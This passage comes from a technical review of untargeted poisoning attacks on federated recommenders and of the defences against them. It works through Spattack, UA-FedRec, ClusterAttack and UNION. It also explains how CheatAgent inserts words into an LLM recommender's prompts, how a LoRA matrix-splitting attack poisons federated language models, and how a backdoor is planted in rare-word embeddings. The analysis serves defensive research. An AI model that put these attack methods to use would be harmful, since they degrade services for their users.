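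The resistance to false clicks might also protect such recommenders against untargeted data poisoning, though Guan and colleagues tested only promotion attacks. It would offer less protection in a federated system where clients can falsify the model's weights, as they do in UA-FedRec.

*CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2024) describes an untargeted attack that tampers with the text a trained recommender receives when a user asks for a recommendation, rather than poisoning the model. One of its targets, P5, turns a user's history into a written question and has a language model generate the answer. The attacker hides each word or item in the question in turn to find which matter most to the answer. A second language model then suggests words or items to insert next to them, and the attacker improves the suggestions by observing how P5's output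 probabilities change.

At most three insertions cut HR@5 on the MovieLens data from 0.2116 to 0.0614, a loss of 71%. The loss was 70% on data from the music service Last.fm and 31% on data from the shopping site Taobao. Inserting random words into the MovieLens questions reduced hits by only 8%.

The losses on the MovieLens and Last.fm data are larger than any that ClusterAttack caused, but the attacker in *CheatAgent* has to alter each victim's question, and the recommendations recover as soon as the alteration stops. A poisoned model gives bad recommendations to everyone who uses it until further training repairs it. Ning and colleagues also choose the insertions by measuring how much they lower the probability of the item the user went on to choose. A real attacker would rarely know that item in advance, so the results probably overstate what such an attack could do in practice.

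Research on federated language models suggests how someone might poison a federated recommender of this kind. Fine-tuning a whole language model on a phone takes a lot of computing resources, so many systems use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which each client trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product determines the change to the model. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu et al., 2026) points out that clients send the two matrices separately and that the server never checks their product.

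For example, if A and B were single numbers instead of matrices, some honest clients might send A = 2 and B = 0.5 and others A = 0.5 and B = 2, so the product would always be 1. A malicious client could send A = 2 and B = 2, which are both values that honest clients also send, but their product is 4. Dong and colleagues built an attack on this principle that standard anomaly detectors missed. It worked on three families of language models, including LLaMA and GPT-2, but they did not test it on recommenders. A federated recommender that fine-tuned a language model in the same way would have the same weakness, and an attacker could combine this attack with an objective like UA-FedRec's.

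## Overwhelming items that few users have rated

ClusterAttack and UA-FedRec rely on pushing embeddings in a harmful direction. Zhang and colleagues start instead from how many updates each item receives. Most items in a catalogue have few users, so a group of malicious clients that is a tiny minority overall can still outnumber the honest clients that update such an item. They call their family of attacks Spattack. (The subgroup promotion attack by Yan and colleagues has the same name. Bo Yan and Chuan Shi are authors of both papers, but the methods are different.)

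### How a small minority becomes a majority

Suppose 1,000 clients train an image classifier and 50 of them are malicious. Each client sends a value for every weight, so the server receives 950 honest values and 50 false ones per weight, and the median lies well inside the honest range. The median's breakdown point is one half, meaning that it gives no protection once more than half of the inputs are malicious.

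Suppose the same clients train a game recommender, and only 20 of the honest users have played a certain game. The server updates that game's embedding with the median over only the clients that sent an update for it. All 50 malicious clients can send one, so they can outnumber the 20 honest clients by more than two to one.

The four honest gradients from the earlier aggregation example, −1.0, −0.7, −0.6 and −0.2, have a median of −0.65. If three malicious clients each send +0.5, the median becomes −0.2, the weakest of the honest values. With five malicious clients, it becomes +0.5 and the server moves the embedding the wrong way.

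In general, let d be the number of honest updates for an item, ñ the number of malicious clients, all of which update it, and α the breakdown point. The malicious fraction is ñ/(d + ñ), and it exceeds α when

d < ñ(1 − α)/α

For the median, α is one half, so the attacker can capture any item with fewer than ñ honest updates. A trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the values at each end has an α of one quarter, which exposes every item with fewer than 3ñ honest updates.

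Zhang and colleagues apply this to their Steam data, which has 3,753 users and 5,134 games. If 5% of clients are malicious, the attacker controls 197 of them. The average game has 22 interactions, and 97% of the games have fewer than 200.

But the remaining 3% of games, about 154, have over 200 interactions each and so make up at least 27% of all interactions in the data. The attacker can't capture these games in this way, but the games can still lose their places in users' lists if the attack gives obscure games high scores.

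Regardless of the service's size, an attacker who controls a share m of all clients outnumbers honest clients on any item that fewer than m/(1 − m) of honest users have interacted with. If m is 5%, the threshold is about 5.3% of honest users. At 0.01%, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, an attacker on a service with 10 million users would have 1,000 clients and could capture items with fewer than 1,000 honest users. Such items might make up much of a large catalogue, but each would matter to fewer than one user in 10,000.

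### The power-law result and its assumptions

To estimate how much of a catalogue is exposed, Zhang and colleagues assume that popularity follows a power law. The probability that an item has x interactions is

p(x) = C x^(−β)

where β determines how quickly popularity falls off and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Integrating from x upwards gives the share of items with more than x interactions, C x^(1−β)/(β − 1). The attacker can capture the items below the threshold, so the exposed share is

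1 − C/(β − 1) × (ñ(1 − α)/α)^(1−β)

If the counts start at 1, C equals β − 1 and the first factor disappears. A β of about 1.66 then reproduces the Steam figure of 97% for 197 malicious clients and the median. With the same β, the formula gives 91% for 37 malicious clients (a 1% share) and 60% for four. Cutting the number of malicious clients from 197 to 37 would spare only a few more games.

The proposition's claim that "at least" this share of items can be broken is too strong. The claim depends on the assumptions that every malicious client updates every item and that only users who have interacted with an item send honest updates for it. Relaxing either assumption lowers the share.

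Honest clients also update the random negative items in their training pairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, include these in a formula for the expected malicious fraction of an item's updates:

m / ((1 − m)p + m)

Here p is the probability that an honest client's training set contains the item, as a positive or a negative. The formula also applies when the server randomly selects only some clients per round, because this reduces the numbers of honest and malicious clients by the same proportion.

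On MovieLens-100K, the small film dataset that Zhang, Li and colleagues use for their defence tests, p isn't tiny for obscure items, although they argue that it is and that robust rules must therefore fail. The average user has rated 106 of the 1,682 films. With one random negative per positive, the chance that her client draws a given film she hasn't rated is 106/(1,682 − 106), or 6.7%. At a malicious share of 5%, the malicious fraction for a film that nobody has rated is then about 44%, just short of a majority. This may be why the median completely blocked their item-promotion attack on matrix factorization at that share.

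Steam users have played only 31 games on average, so random negatives add about 22 honest updates per game. This makes little difference with 197 malicious clients, but with 37 it lowers the median's threshold from 37 interactions to about 15.

### Four versions of Spattack

When the server uses plain averaging, one malicious client can set the average to any value, so the attacker doesn't need a majority. In a separate proposition for recommenders, Zhang and colleagues state that a client can stop the item embeddings from being trained by setting the average to zero for every item.

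Their four versions of Spattack differ in what the attacker knows and how many items each malicious client updates.

| Version | Knows honest gradients | Items per malicious client | False gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-D | Yes | All | The honest total reversed, divided among the malicious clients |
| O-S | Yes | At most as many as the most active honest user | As for O-D |
| L-D | No | All | Random noise |
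| L-S | No | At most as many as the most active honest user | Random noise |

The four honest gradients in the example add up to −2.5, so five O-D clients would cancel them by sending +0.5 each. With averaging, the film's embedding stays where it is. With the median, the output is +0.5, so the defence makes the result worse by moving the embedding away from where honest users want it. When Zhang and colleagues attacked FedGNN, a recommender based on a graph neural network, with 10% malicious clients, the attack also did more harm with the median than with no defence.

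The false gradients in O-D can also be short. Each is the average honest gradient, reversed and multiplied by d/ñ, the ratio of honest updates to malicious clients. When an item has fewer honest updates than malicious clients, the false gradient is shorter than the average honest one, so norm bounding doesn't change it. On a film with 1,000 ratings and 61 malicious clients, the false gradient has to be about 16 times as long as the average, and norm bounding would shrink it.

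The L versions draw every number in the false gradient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All malicious clients send the same numbers, since independent noise would largely cancel out. With 32 numbers per embedding, the false gradient has a typical length of 5.7. User embeddings in these experiments start with a length of about 0.06, and the item gradient from a single BPR pair can be no longer than the user embedding. The false gradient is therefore initially about a hundred times that limit. A check on length would easily catch it, but taking the median doesn't involve one.

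In the S versions, each malicious client picks its items at random, with popular items more likely to be chosen. This makes the client look more like an honest one, but it concentrates the attack on the items that are hardest to capture.

### Damage without a defence

Zhang and colleagues attacked matrix factorization on Steam and two film-rating datasets, MovieLens-100K (943 users) and the larger MovieLens-1M. Training lasted 200 epochs, and the attack started in the first. The table gives HR@10 with 3% malicious users. Random guessing would give an HR@10 of 0.099.

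| Data | No attack | L-S | L-D | O-S | O-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.405 | 0.216 (−47%) | 0.160 (−60%) | 0.100 (−75%) | 0.094 (−77%) |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.463 | 0.214 (−54%) | 0.194 (−58%) | 0.175 (−62%) | 0.168 (−64%) |
| Steam | 0.693 | 0.083 (−88%) | 0.032 (−95%) | 0.131 (−81%) | 0.129 (−81%) |

On MovieLens-100K, the attacker who knows the honest gradients needs only one malicious client to reduce the recommender to guessing. With one client, O-D lowered HR@10 to 0.100, as the proposition about averaging predicts, and O-S lowered it to 0.247.

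The results on the larger film dataset fit the theory less well. The malicious clients in O-D should cancel the honest total exactly, however many there are. Yet HR@10 fell from 0.215 with 1% malicious clients to 0.168 with 3% and 0.137 with 5%. This decline suggests that the cancellation was incomplete in that test, though the paper doesn't explain it.

On Steam, random noise does more damage than exact cancellation and pushes HR@10 well below chance, possibly because noise moves obscure games the most, as they have few honest updates to dilute it. Some of these games get very high scores and fill the top ten, while the hidden games, which tend to be more popular, stay in the middle of the ranking.

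The effect also depends on when the attack starts. In another test on Steam, with 10% of clients malicious and no defence, Zhang and colleagues started the attack after 0, 20, 40 or 60 epochs. The O versions stopped the model from improving further, whereas the L versions made its accuracy fall sharply. A running service normally has a trained model already. Against plain averaging, O-D would prevent that model from learning about new items and changing tastes, but it would not immediately cause the losses in the table, whereas noise could.

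### Damage with robust aggregation

The next table shows the percentage of HR@10 lost under O-D, the strongest version of the attack. Each cell gives the losses when 1%, 3% and 5% of clients are malicious, relative to the same rule's HR@10 without an attack.

| Data | Average interactions per item | Malicious clients | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 59 | 9 / 29 / 49 | 9 / 29 / 81 | 14 / 70 / 82 | 0 / 85 / 71 | 18 / 45 / 74 |
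| MovieLens-1M | 270 | 61 / 186 / 317 | 5 / 82 / 80 | 10 / 82 / 81 | 4 / 79 / 75 | 2 / 5 / 54 |
| Steam | 22 | 37 / 116 / 197 | 54 / 84 / 89 | 64 / 90 / 92 | 55 / 85 / 88 | 81 / 81 / 81 |

When 1% of clients were malicious, the defences mostly held on films, with losses between 0% and 18%. They failed on Steam, where even 37 malicious clients outnumber the honest users of an average game. At 5%, every rule lost more than half its accuracy on all three datasets.

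Krum's loss on MovieLens-100K was 0%, but its HR@10 was only about 0.31 with or without the attack, compared with 0.41 for plain averaging without an attack. Krum is also particularly vulnerable to this attack because the malicious updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero. If the server sets f to the true number of malicious clients, the malicious updates get a perfect score on any item with up to ñ + 1 honest updates.

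Norm bounding did best on MovieLens-1M, losing 5% at a share of 3%, and worst on Steam at a share of 1%. This fits the lengths of the false gradients, which have to be long for popular films but can be short for obscure games.

The median does worse on MovieLens-1M at 3% than the majority condition suggests. An average film has 270 honest ratings against 186 malicious clients, so the malicious clients are still in the minority. But if all the false values lie above the honest ones, the median falls at about the 84th percentile of the honest values. Where honest users disagree, that value can easily have the wrong sign.

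The original guarantee for the median and the trimmed mean allows for such an error. In 2018, Yin and colleagues proved that the error of both methods includes a term proportional to the fraction of malicious clients divided by the square root of the number of examples per client. This term is small when each client holds plenty of data, but a recommender's client usually has only one interaction with any given item.

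The versions without knowledge of honest gradients were tested against the same rules, with malicious clients making up 5%, 10% and 15% of all clients. On MovieLens-100K, L-D reduced HR@10 under the median by only 6% at a 5% share, but by 94% at 10%. Between those shares, the number of malicious clients rises from 49 to 105, passing the average of 59 interactions per film. On MovieLens-1M, a 5% share is 317 malicious clients, which exceeds the average of 270 interactions per film, and HR@10 under the median fell by 81%. This is good evidence that the number of honest updates per item matters more than the overall share of malicious clients.

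At a share of 10%, L-D reduces performance by 81% to 97% against the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this holds for robust aggregation in general, but with norm bounding, HR@10 fell by only 23% on MovieLens-100K and 27% on MovieLens-1M. On Steam, it fell by over 90% at every share, even with norm bounding.

Limiting the number of items per client weakens the attack, though often not by much. At 5%, the median on MovieLens-100K lost 46% of HR@10 under O-S and 81% under O-D. On MovieLens-1M and Steam, it lost 80% to 90% under both attacks. The trimmed mean and Krum have no results under the S versions, because both rules must be given the number of malicious updates in advance, and in these versions that number varies from item to item.

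Oddly, at a share of 1%, O-S raised HR@5 on Steam by 20% but lowered HR@10 by 9% when the server used the median. Small differences between the results on Steam are therefore weak evidence.

### What the attacker would have to know and hide

O-D and O-S are worst cases because the attacker must see every honest gradient before sending false ones. Zhang and colleagues cite the noise attacks as proof that hiding honest gradients would not protect the recommender.

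A real attacker could know something in between. A malicious client that receives the item embeddings in two consecutive rounds can recover the earlier round's combined gradient by subtracting one set from the other and dividing by the learning rate. Subtracting the malicious clients' own contribution then leaves an estimate of the honest users' combined gradient. With plain averaging, this could bring an attacker without inside access much closer to O-D, but the paper doesn't test this.

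L-S also has a hidden requirement: its clients choose items by popularity, so they need to know how popular items are. They could get this information from public sales charts or from the training process. Popular items' embeddings change more and for longer during training, and Zhang, Li and colleagues show that malicious clients can identify popular items by tracking those changes.

The D versions are harder to hide because their clients update the whole catalogue. The S versions limit how many items each client can update, but only to the number for the most active user. If all 197 malicious clients on Steam reach that limit, the server will have 197 accounts that match its most active user. A stricter limit, closer to the average user's activity, would test stealth better.

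Within each of the D versions, all malicious clients also send identical gradients. A server could search for duplicates, and an attacker could respond by varying the gradients slightly. With SecEmb by Mai et al., the server sees only the combined update, so it could not search for duplicates or count the items each client updates.

The experiments don't test L-S, the most realistic version, with a low share of malicious clients. The lowest share is 3% without a defence and 5% with one, and even 3% is 300 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model poisoning. At 5%, a recommender defended by median aggregation lost 3% of its HR@10 on MovieLens-100K, 52% on MovieLens-1M and 84% on Steam.

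All clients also take part in every epoch, which large services would avoid. But selecting clients at random wouldn't necessarily help the defender. If the server drew 50 Steam users at random, an average game would have about 0.3 players among them. A single malicious client in that round would be the only one to update about three-quarters of such games, ignoring random negatives.

### The search for a rule that protects tail items

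Sparse aggregation also occurs in other federated models, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as unique to recommenders. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that language models also use embedding tables, and that each client can usefully update only a small part of them. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), Yoo and Kwak exploited this by poisoning the embeddings of rare words. With less than 1% of clients malicious, they could control a text classifier's output on sentences containing those words without reducing its accuracy on others.

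Requiring a minimum number of client updates before changing an item's embedding is a limited defence, because malicious clients count towards the minimum. To guarantee an honest majority against 197 malicious clients, the server would have to wait for 395 updates, and the embeddings of about 97% of the Steam games would never change during the attack.

Methods that help models learn about rare items can also strengthen attacks on those items. *Federated Submodel Optimization for Hot and Cold Data Features* (2021) introduces FedSubAvg to address slow training, not attacks. The method multiplies the combined update for each parameter by N/n, where N is the number of all clients and n is the number whose data involve that parameter. If two of 50 clients update a game's parameters, the factor is 25. Those parameters then train at a normal speed, but the factor magnifies a false gradient as much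 as a genuine one.

Zhang and colleagues leave a robust rule for tail items to future work, and no later method clearly supplies one. Judging by title alone, *Robust Aggregation for Federated Sequential Recommendation with Sparse and Poisoned Data* (Nguyen, 2026) comes closest. According to its abstract, the method reduces the weight of unreliable updates, but the algorithm, FORTRESS, combines them by ordinary averaging, weighted by each client's number of interactions. The server then pushes suspicious items away from popular ones, which hinders item promotion but doesn't repair a tail item that malicious clients have corrupted.

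Mi and colleagues list two defences against untargeted attacks, UNION and ConDA. ConDA estimates how much each client contributes and combines the gradients through decentralized voting and knowledge distillation, a technique for training one model on the outputs of others. They mention no special treatment of items with few ratings in either defence.

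## What defences achieve and what they cost

A robust aggregation rule runs in every round of training, so an operator has to weigh its protection against any loss of accuracy when nobody attacks. Yi and colleagues measured that loss on news recommenders with no malicious clients. On the MIND data, replacing the average with the median lowered the AUC of NRMS from 66.73 to 56.05, almost as far as their own attack, UA-FedRec, which lowered it to 55.81 when the server had no defence.

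### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

The table gives the AUC of NRMS in per cent, where random guessing scores 50. The attack columns have gaps because Yi and colleagues tested UA-FedRec only against the two rules that had lowered AUC little when there was no attack.

| Rule | MIND, no attack | MIND, UA-FedRec | Feeds, no attack | Feeds, UA-FedRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66.73 | 55.81 | 65.05 | 58.96 |
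| Norm bounding | 66.92 | 57.00 | 64.97 | 59.73 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.80 | 60.30 | 62.51 | 61.02 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.64 | – | 61.31 | – |
| Krum | 56.97 | – | 62.15 | – |
| Median | 56.05 | – | 60.56 | – |

Tests on film data broadly agree on which defences reduce accuracy most. Wu and colleagues found that the median, the trimmed mean and Krum sometimes reduced accuracy more than an attack on an undefended recommender did. Yu and colleagues found that the trimmed mean and Krum greatly reduced accuracy, as did FL-WBC, a defence in which honest clients mask part of their gradients with random noise. In both papers, Multi-Krum and norm bounding reduced accuracy only slightly.

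Norm bounding has little downside only if the operator picks a suitable threshold. Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 2. Yu and colleagues used 0.1 for matrix factorization, but 1.5 and 2.5 for SASRec on their two datasets. A threshold that suits one model can therefore be 25 times too high or too low for another.

### Why varied tastes make honest users look malicious

An honest client's gradient for an item is a multiple of its private user embedding, so two people who like the same film for different reasons send gradients that point in different directions. Suppose four users have the embeddings (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3), and all four have enjoyed a film that the model ranks too low. If the factor 1 − σ is 0.5 for each of them, they send:

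- (−1.5, 0, 0, 0)
- (0, −1.5, 0, 0)
- (0, 0, −1.5, 0)
- (0, 0, 0, −1.5)

The average is −0.375 in every position, so the server raises all four numbers and the film's score goes up for everyone. The median is 0 in every position because three of the four values there are 0, so the film's embedding doesn't move, although all four users agree about the film and nobody is attacking.

Now a malicious client sends (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which would lower the film's score for all four users. Its squared distance to each honest gradient is 3.51, while the squared distance between any two honest gradients is 4.5. With five updates and f set to 1, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The malicious update has the lowest score, 7.0 compared with 8.0 for each honest one, so Krum selects it and discards the rest.

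Real tastes overlap more than this, but the same problem appears in practice. According to *FedRecAttack* (2022), a paper on promoting items, both detection and robust aggregation are harder in recommenders than in other federated systems because users' embeddings differ widely. Wu and colleagues warn that filtering out the gradients of users with unusual tastes may make those users' recommendations much worse. An average over all users would partly hide this harm.

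Honest updates probably vary even more when each client has little data. Median aggregation lowered NRMS's performance by 10.7 points on MIND but only 4.5 on Feeds, where clients have several times as much data. The amount of data per client can't be the whole explanation, because Multi-Krum lowered performance more on Feeds (2.5 points) than on MIND (0.9).

### How the attacks fare against the affordable rules

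Wu and colleagues tested five robust aggregation rules on film data with 5% of clients malicious. Norm bounding fully stopped the general attacks borrowed from other kinds of federated learning, while Multi-Krum stopped them only partly, perhaps because it also excluded some honest gradients. FedAttack reduced accuracy under all five rules. It changes only the training examples, so the ordinary training code produces its gradients, and few of them exceed the length limit that norm bounding sets.

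Yi and colleagues' FedAttack results do not show that the defences work. With 1% of clients malicious, the attack changed AUC by less than 0.2 points under both norm bounding and Multi-Krum, but it also had no real effect on their news recommenders without a defence.

Yu and colleagues found that Multi-Krum and norm bounding weakened most attacks on film data when 1% of clients were malicious, but neither rule effectively stopped ClusterAttack. The attacker already keeps the norm of each false item gradient plausible, and honest gradients vary enough to make the false ones hard to distinguish.

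Norm bounding recovered only 1.2 of the 10.9 points that NRMS lost on MIND under UA-FedRec. The false updates are again limited in length, and the version tested still gave more weight to clients that claimed more training examples, so a malicious client could keep the extra weight it gained by exaggerating its count.

Whether Multi-Krum is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. On Feeds, it lowered NRMS's AUC by 2.5 points without an attack and raised it by 2.1 points under attack. An operator who cares only about average AUC would therefore benefit from it there only if UA-FedRec were active more than about 55% of the time. On MIND, where it lowered AUC by 0.9 points without an attack and raised it by 4.5 points under attack, the threshold is about 17%. Both thresholds are high for a service that has never seen such an attack.

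Yi and colleagues suggest three remedies for future work. The server could use the public text of articles to identify similar ones, then look for updates that drive them apart. It could also limit the weight of clients that report many examples, or try to detect malicious changes to the user model. The weight limit seems the easiest to add, and removing the exaggerated example counts weakened UA-FedRec in their tests.

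### Training a detector

A server can also use a trained classifier to detect malicious gradients. To favour this defence, Wu and colleagues assumed that the server already had examples of the attack. They first ran the attack and collected its gradients, then trained a neural network to classify each client's gradient by comparing it with the average gradient of all clients. In a second run, the server excluded every update that the network flagged.

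All the attacks became weaker. The network recognised Fang's gradients most easily, because they resemble one another and are longer and more variable than normal ones. It was much worse at recognising FedAttack, which remained the most damaging attack even with the detector running. A real server would face a harder task, since it would rarely have labelled examples of an attack it has not yet discovered.

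Because few clients are malicious, any such detector is likely to exclude many honest ones. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of honest and malicious gradients, but in operation 95% of clients were honest. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 70% of each kind. Among 1,000 clients, of whom 50 are malicious, it would catch 35 attackers and also exclude 285 honest clients. About nine in ten exclusions would be mistakes, rising to 98% if only 1% of clients were malicious.

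### Inspecting gradients when clients use Adam

Chen and colleagues found a different weakness in how servers look for malicious clients. Their clients train with Adam, which moves a parameter according to a running average of past gradients, m, and another of their squares, v. For a new gradient g,

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new parameter = old parameter − η × m/√v

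where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. (The full method also corrects η in early rounds and adds a tiny constant to √v.) Since past gradients, mostly from honest clients, strongly influence m, a false gradient may change the parameter only slightly. Chen and colleagues plotted the reports of 58 honest and 32 malicious clients in one round, and the two groups were harder to tell apart by their parameters than by their gradients.

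In the camouflage attack, a malicious client makes its parameters match honest ones exactly. Suppose β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5 and both old averages are 1.

| | Gradient g | m | v | m/√v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Malicious client | 5 | 3 | 13 | 0.83 |

Both clients report the same new parameter, although the malicious client's m and v are much larger.

The defence is for the server to work back to the gradient. It knows the old m and receives the new one, so

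g = (m − β₁ × old m)/(1 − β₁)

For the malicious client, this gives (3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 5. The client can't avoid detection by reporting a false m, because the server can check whether m, v and the parameter are consistent under Adam's rules. Chen and colleagues then apply Krum to the recovered gradients and average the reports of the clients that pass.

The tests used music data from Last.fm, film data from MovieLens-100K and two collections from CiteULike, a site for saving scientific articles. Malicious clients made up 20%, 30% or 40% of the total and used gradient ascent, the sign-reversal attack described earlier. The defence outperformed ordinary Krum, the trimmed mean and a method called RFA on all four datasets. On Last.fm with 40% malicious clients, its precision for the top recommendation was 33.7% higher than the best alternative's.

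The comparison with ordinary Krum is good evidence that gradients are the better thing to inspect in this system. But it leaves out the camouflage attack, on the grounds that the other defences could not stop it. Gradient ascent is also much cruder than ClusterAttack or UA-FedRec, whose gradients a server can fail to recognise even when it inspects them directly.

The accompanying guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues call a defence resilient if, over a fixed number of rounds, the accepted clients' values of m, v and the parameters differ from those of honest clients by no more than some constant in total. They prove this under three conditions:

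- Every gradient, including the malicious ones, is shorter than some maximum length.
- After some point in training, no entry of v falls below a positive minimum.
- The gradients that pass the filter stay within a constant total distance of the honest ones.

The third condition assumes that the filter keeps bad gradients out, which is much of what an operator would want to know. Even a server that accepts every update meets the condition as written if every gradient has a maximum length and the number of rounds is fixed, because the total distance then has an upper limit. A useful guarantee would have to show that the constant is small.

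The second condition is doubtful for tail items. In each round when no client sends a gradient for an item, its v is multiplied by β₂. With β₂ at 0.999, a common setting, v falls to 37% of its value after 1,000 such rounds.

### How UNION keeps items apart

Yu and colleagues designed both ClusterAttack and UNION, which they describe as the first defence specialised for federated recommenders. ClusterAttack pushes item embeddings into dense clusters, so UNION has honest clients spread the embeddings out and then checks for updates that don't.

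The clients' part is an extra training task. For each item in a user's history, the client picks another item from the history as a partner and 15 random items that the user has not interacted with. If v is the item's embedding, p its partner's and n₁ to n₁₅ the others', the client minimises

loss = −log [e^(v·p) ÷ (e^(v·p) + e^(v·n₁) + … + e^(v·n₁₅))]

If v has the same dot product with all 16 items, the loss is log 16, or 2.77. If its dot product with the partner is 3 higher than with the others, the loss falls to 0.56. Researchers call this contrastive learning, and Wang and Isola proved earlier that, with enough random items, minimising the loss pushes embeddings towards an even spread. The client adds this loss to the usual BPR loss with equal weight.

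The server then checks each update separately:

1. It applies the update to a copy of the item embeddings.
2. It draws 500 random items and computes the average squared distance between the 124,750 possible pairs. This is the update's spread.
3. After doing this for every client, it tests whether the spreads form one group or two.
4. If there are two groups, it discards all the updates in the smaller one. Otherwise it keeps everything.
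5. It combines the remaining updates with a rule such as Multi-Krum or norm bounding.

In step 3, the server tests whether splitting the spreads into two groups reduces the sum of squared distances to the group mean by more than it would for random numbers. Suppose five updates have spreads that, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 and 1. The sum is 0.74 when all five are in one group. Putting the first update in its own group reduces the sum to 0.003, a factor of about 200. Splitting many evenly scattered random numbers in half reduces it by a factor of only about four. The server would therefore conclude that there are two groups and discard the first update.

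The two parts depend on each other. When Yu and colleagues removed the extra training task, honest and malicious updates had similar spreads and the server could not tell them apart. With the task in place, the spreads fell into two distinct groups.

### What UNION achieved

When 1% of clients were malicious and the server had no defence, ClusterAttack cut the hit rate of matrix factorization on film data by 31%. The loss was 4.8% when the server combined UNION with Multi-Krum, and 2.8% when it combined UNION with norm bounding. The next table shows how HR@5 changed when 5% of clients were malicious, relative to a baseline of 0.0355 for a recommender with no defence and no attack.

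| Attack, 5% malicious | No defence | UNION and Multi-Krum | UNION and norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAttack | −10.0% | −3.1% | −1.7% |
| LIE | −11.3% | −2.9% | −2.4% |
| Fang | −21.3% | −2.7% | −2.4% |
| ClusterAttack | −45.1% | −7.3% | −5.6% |

In these tests, UNION prevented most of the damage from ClusterAttack and also helped against attacks that do not aim to form clusters. Spreading the embeddings seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, since the small losses in the last column include any caused by the defence itself.

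An attacker can read the extra training task in a malicious client's software, so Yu and colleagues also tested an attack that takes it into account. The malicious client minimises ClusterAttack's loss plus the contrastive loss to make its update resemble an honest one. The attack failed, with hits falling by only 0.7% under Multi-Krum and rising by 0.5% under norm bounding. The two losses conflict, so an update that looks honest enough to get past the defence also does little damage.

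UNION may increase the size of clients' uploads. An average film user has rated 166 films, and drawing 15 random films for each one means about 2,500 draws from the 3,540 films she has not rated. If her client processes her whole history in one round, it sends gradients for roughly 1,950 films instead of about 330.

### What could still defeat UNION

Adding the contrastive loss is probably not the attacker's best way to adapt. UNION's server measures the average distance over all pairs, which can be the same for evenly spread items as for tight clusters that are far apart. In the earlier four-film example of ClusterAttack, the attack lowered the average squared distance from 11.7 to 9.7. If the attacker also moved the centres of the two clusters about 10% further apart, the average would return to 11.7, and the films within each cluster would still be almost impossible to tell apart.

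A malicious client could work out how far to push the clusters. It has real user data and the honest training code, so it can compute an honest update, measure the resulting spread and adjust its false update to match. Yu and colleagues did not test this. The attacker would still have to keep each gradient to a plausible length, which would slow the attack.

The server could close this gap by using the measure that Yu and colleagues simplified to get theirs. That measure averages e^(−t × squared distance) over all pairs, for some positive t. Very close pairs dominate the average, so tight clusters would stand out however far apart the clusters were.

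Attacks can also evade the filter by damaging recommendations without changing the spread. UA-FedRec pushes similar articles apart while pulling dissimilar ones together, so its effect on the average distance is hard to predict. To test for it, the server would also have to run each client's version of the news model on 500 articles, which comes to 25,000 articles per round with 50 clients.

UNION's evaluation lacks an important test against Spattack, which defeats rules that combine updates item by item. Zhang and colleagues included ClusterAttack in their comparison of attacks but did not include UNION among the defences. UNION has an advantage against Spattack because it accepts or rejects a client's whole update, so malicious clients who make up 5% of a round remain a minority even if they outnumber honest users of an obscure game. The server still has to recognise them by the spread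 they produce. Random noise on every item would probably change the spread noticeably, but reversed honest gradients are less certain to do so, because each can be very small.

UNION can also make mistakes when nobody attacks. If a few heavy users produce a noticeably different spread from everyone else, the server may take them for attackers and discard their updates.

### Newer defences and what they were tested on

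*Defending federated recommender systems against untargeted attacks* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents ConDA, a defence that evaluates clients by whether their updates help. ConDA estimates each client's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much one participant adds to a group's result, averaged over the orders in which participants could join.

Suppose a model scores 20 with neither of two clients, 30 with only the honest one, 15 with only the malicious one and 28 with both. Adding the malicious client lowers the score by 5 if it joins first and by 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value, the average change, is −3.5. The honest client's Shapley value is +11.5.

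Calculating the contributions of 50 clients exactly would involve 2⁵⁰ possible groups, or about a million billion, and the server has no user data with which to score them. Liang and colleagues therefore use a faster approximation and have the clients estimate the contributions. A majority vote limits the influence of clients that report false estimates. The server then takes the contributions into account when it combines the updates by knowledge distillation.

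Liang and colleagues built ConDA specifically to counter untargeted attacks, and report that it outperformed other robust aggregation schemes on data from a film service and a music service. It may again be weak on tail items. If voters judge an update by their own histories, most will have no data on an obscure album and may not notice a malicious update to it.

In their discussion of untargeted attacks, Mi and colleagues mention another defence, GuardCQ, which also looks for malicious interactions by measuring contributions. Its designers introduced it alongside their own attack, FRecAttack², as Yu and colleagues did with UNION and ClusterAttack.

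Other recent defences address item promotion. *Robust Federated Contrastive Recommender System against Model Poisoning Attack* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses contrastive learning, as UNION does, to try to improve both accuracy on sparse data and resistance to poisoning. The 2025 version has a narrower title, *Robust federated contrastive recommender system against targeted model poisoning attack*. The technique it shares with UNION is not enough reason to count it as a defence against untargeted attacks.

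Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a defence that adds two penalties to honest clients' training. These make it harder for an attacker to move a chosen item's embedding towards those of popular items, or to use popular items' embeddings as a substitute for private user embeddings. They tested the penalties against promotion attacks, using two types of recommender and three datasets. An untargeted attacker has no chosen item and needs neither technique, so there is little reason to expect the same protection against untargeted attacks.

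### When the server cannot see individual updates

Krum, the median, UNION and Wu and colleagues' detector all require the server to examine each client's update. But because individual updates leak private information, many federated systems use secure aggregation, which gives the server only the total of the updates.

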